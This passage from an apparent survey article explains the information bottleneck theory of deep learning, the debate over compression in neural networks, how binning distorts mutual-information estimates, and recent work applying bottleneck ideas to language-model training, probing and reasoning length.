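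Their argument rests on a bound for finite samples. If a layer can take K values and there are n training examples, the information about the label measured on those examples can exceed the true figure by an amount proportional to K/√n. They take K to be about 2^I(X;T), so each extra bit doubles the possible error, and offsetting it takes four times as many examples. Because the bound is a worst-case guarantee, it shows that a compressed layer is safe without showing that an uncompressed one will fail.

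Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported the experiments two years later in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small networks on an artificial task in which each input consisted of 12 yes-or-no values, so they could go through all 4,096 possible inputs. Each unit used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into.

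The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Early on, different batches move the weights in similar directions. After about 350 passes, the directions mostly differ, so the weights drift at random, limited only by the need to keep errors low, and the drift removes details of the input that the label doesn't depend on. The trained layers ended up very close to the information curve, and the researchers believed that compression was largely why the networks didn't overfit.

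One of their own results is hard to reconcile with that belief. When they trained networks on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also destroyed information about the label. They attributed most of this overfitting to the compression itself.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained their networks without imposing a limit on information. They inferred the compression from the neurons' binned outputs, and critics soon challenged the binning.

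### The reply

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested three claims: that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. They found that none holds in general.

The compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With tanh, it appeared even when they computed every training step from the full training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. They also found that compression and generalisation did not always occur together. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the network did compress that part, but while it was fitting the labels, and its total information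 about the input could rise throughout training.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected their critics' method of estimating mutual information. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) later reported both phases again. By then the argument was mostly about measurement, and the 2019 version of the critics' paper had attributed the original findings to the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information.

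Zaidi and colleagues describe a proven bound on generalisation error that depends on the mutual information between the training set and the learning algorithm's output. This differs from the information a layer keeps about its input, since a layer could preserve every detail of an image even if the network's weights revealed very little about the images used in training.

### Why the numbers depend on the bins

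Once an ordinary network is trained, the same input always gives the same output. If the inputs are continuous and a layer's output varies continuously with them, I(X;T) is infinite, for the same reason that learning a project's exact value would take infinitely many bits. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and each leads to a different output, I(X;T) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. I(X;T) doesn't change in either case, so it can't be used to detect compression. Researchers therefore sort the outputs into bins or add noise to them, but their estimate of I(X;T) then depends on the bins or noise they choose.

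A single unit is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The unit multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh or ReLU, and a researcher sorts the result into bins of width 1/15, as in the 2017 experiments. The measured information is then:

| Weight | tanh, bits | ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
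| 100 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

The tanh unit loses no information, because different inputs always give different outputs. Its measured information falls at large weights because nearly all the outputs fall into the two end bins. ReLU's output has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps rising as the weights grow. Weights usually grow during training, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that the weights in their networks grew significantly. A network of tanh units can therefore show a compression phase without discarding any information.

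The measured fall still shows that the outputs have bunched together, and a later layer that received them at limited precision would get less information from them. But that precision is the researcher's choice, not a property of the network. Networks trained by Alemi and colleagues' method avoid this problem because the noise is part of the network, and the decoder receives the noisy signal.

### Compression in language models

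The idea has since moved on to large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in huge collections of text. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that most of this training is a slow compression of the data. Sorting every unit's output into bins would take far too much memory in such large models, so they measure information differently:

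1. Take the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token and rescale it to length 1, so that it becomes a direction.
2. Compare that direction with 100 random ones and divide the token among them, giving the largest shares to the nearest.
3. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Repeat this for each group of tokens with the same x, and subtract the average entropy within groups from the total.

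Here x is the current token or the last two to four tokens, and y is the same number of following tokens. The researchers average over the layers and divide by the largest possible entropy, so the results lie between 0 and 1.

They applied this to copies of OLMo2, a family of open models, saved at different stages of training. In the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), information about both x and y rose quickly at first. Information about x then fell slowly while the model's prediction error levelled off. The 32-billion version behaved similarly. The 1-billion version went through the same early rise but then oscillated and drifted away from the supposed limit.

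Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern was reversed in Pythia, an older model family. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained, and that the size needed for compression depends on how much data there is to compress. That is plausible, but two model families provide limited evidence for a threshold.

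They also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance. Information about x alone had a correlation of −0.38, and information about y alone had practically none. The ratio had almost no correlation with instruction-following alone (0.07). Average performance correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much information a model's internal state contained about whether people had preferred or rejected the answer it was processing.

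"Optimality" is too strong a name for the ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T). Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true information curve for a full-sized model, so they used the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) as the limit, and they acknowledge that the true curve may be lower. In the analyst's dossier example, the best possible summaries all lie on the true curve, but their ratio is 0.62 at a quarter of a bit and 0.53 at one bit. A model can therefore score higher partly because it carries fewer bits. The line may not even be a limit when x is only the current token. The model's internal state then also depends on earlier tokens that help to predict y, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply.

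The rise and fall itself is better supported. It appeared with 50 random directions as well as 100, and on three sets of text. But these models are as deterministic as the small networks of 2017, and the method still depends on how finely it divides the directions. Conklin and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models and do not estimate the true entropy. As in 2017, they inferred the compression in models that had no imposed budget.

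### Details that survive to the output

If a model compressed its input to only what the answer requires, it would keep very little other information when the answer is yes or no. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?* on three models that read both images and text. They showed each model a picture of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover other facts about the picture from the model's internal state or its output.

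Probes could recover nearly everything from the internal state, including the number and colours of objects that the question had not mentioned. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe identified the target's colour 85% of the time and its size 89% of the time, compared with 12% and 50% by chance.

The model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. From the two highest scores, essentially those for "yes" and "no", the probe could recover almost nothing about the object, with an accuracy of 14% for colour and 56% for size. With the few dozen highest scores, accuracy was back to 84% for colour and 73% for size. Questions often named the colour, but the probes also recovered features of the target that the question didn't mention. With only the top 20 scores, which some companies let users see, the probes did less well but still beat chance on many features, so a user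 might learn things from an uploaded image that the model's owner meant to keep private.

These results don't contradict the slow compression in OLMo2, because a model can lose some information about its input and still keep far more than one answer needs. They count against the idea that a general-purpose model approaches an ideal bottleneck for the question it is answering. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that such a model must also be ready for follow-up questions, so it isn't clear what its relevance variable should be. If y is everything the user might ask next, the sphere's material is relevant. The architecture also makes compression harder, because each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing that total.

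A probe shows that information is available, but not whether the model uses it. The study did not compute mutual information, and none of the three models was trained under an information budget for this task.

### Pricing a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at length. A penalty on each token shortens the reasoning, but it penalizes essential steps as much as redundant ones. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, derive a different penalty from the information bottleneck. The question is x, the written reasoning is t and the answer is y.

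The ordinary bottleneck assumes that whoever predicts y sees only the summary, as the analyst's client does. A language model can look back at the question while it answers. Under the ordinary objective, reasoning that merely repeats the question would get credit for the information the question contains, although it adds nothing. Massoli and colleagues therefore condition on the question and maximise

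I(T;Y|X) − λ I(X;T).

Taken literally, the first term would often be zero. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so reasoning can't add information about the answer in Shannon's sense. Reasoning adds computation, which makes a limited model more likely to get the answer right. In training, the term becomes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For the second term, they use the same kind of upper bound as Alemi and colleagues. A separate language model, which isn't given the question, serves as r(t), and each token's penalty is proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability that this reference model gave it. At the lower of their two main penalty rates, 0.00005 per nat, 5,000 tokens averaging one nat each would incur a total penalty of 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a correct answer. If the reference model gave all tokens the same probability,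 every token would incur the same penalty and the method would reduce to a length penalty.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for two of the four models they trained:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, original | 44.8% | 6,747 |
| Lower price, small reference model | 46.3% | 5,101 |
| Large reference model | 44.7% | 3,370 |
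| Length penalty | 39.7% | 2,334 |
| DLER-7B, original | 54.4% | 2,468 |
| Lower price, large reference model | 54.5% | 2,076 |
| Higher price, large reference model | 52.9% | 1,640 |
| Length penalty | 51.6% | 1,847 |

With the large reference model, DeepScaleR used half as many tokens at almost the same accuracy. The small accuracy gains are less certain, since many are within the margin of error on a single benchmark. Although the training used only mathematics, some of the savings carried over to science and programming. However, one of the smaller models lost 1.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

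A comparison with a flat penalty per token suggests that penalizing surprise doesn't encourage filler, even though filler is predictable and therefore lightly penalized. When the two methods produced answers of about the same length, penalizing surprise was 1.6 to 3.9 points more accurate. Phrases typical of redundant reasoning were also 38% to 50% rarer per token than in the most accurate model trained with a flat penalty. These comparisons support penalizing tokens by surprise, but they don't test whether conditioning on the question matters, because none of the competing methods was an ordinary bottleneck.

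Here the engineers did limit information, by penalizing it. Because the reward counts correct answers, the final objective is a payoff minus a penalty coefficient times a bound on mutual information. This makes it closer to rational inattention than to the information bottleneck it came from.

In *I²B-LPO*, Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also build a bottleneck score into the training of reasoning models, without conditioning it on the question. They generate varied lines of reasoning, keep those with the best scores and add the score to the reward. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 81.5%. It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the score, since the method also changes how the model explores alternatives. The answers also grew from 661 tokens to 1,080, which the score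 does not penalize because it is an average per token.
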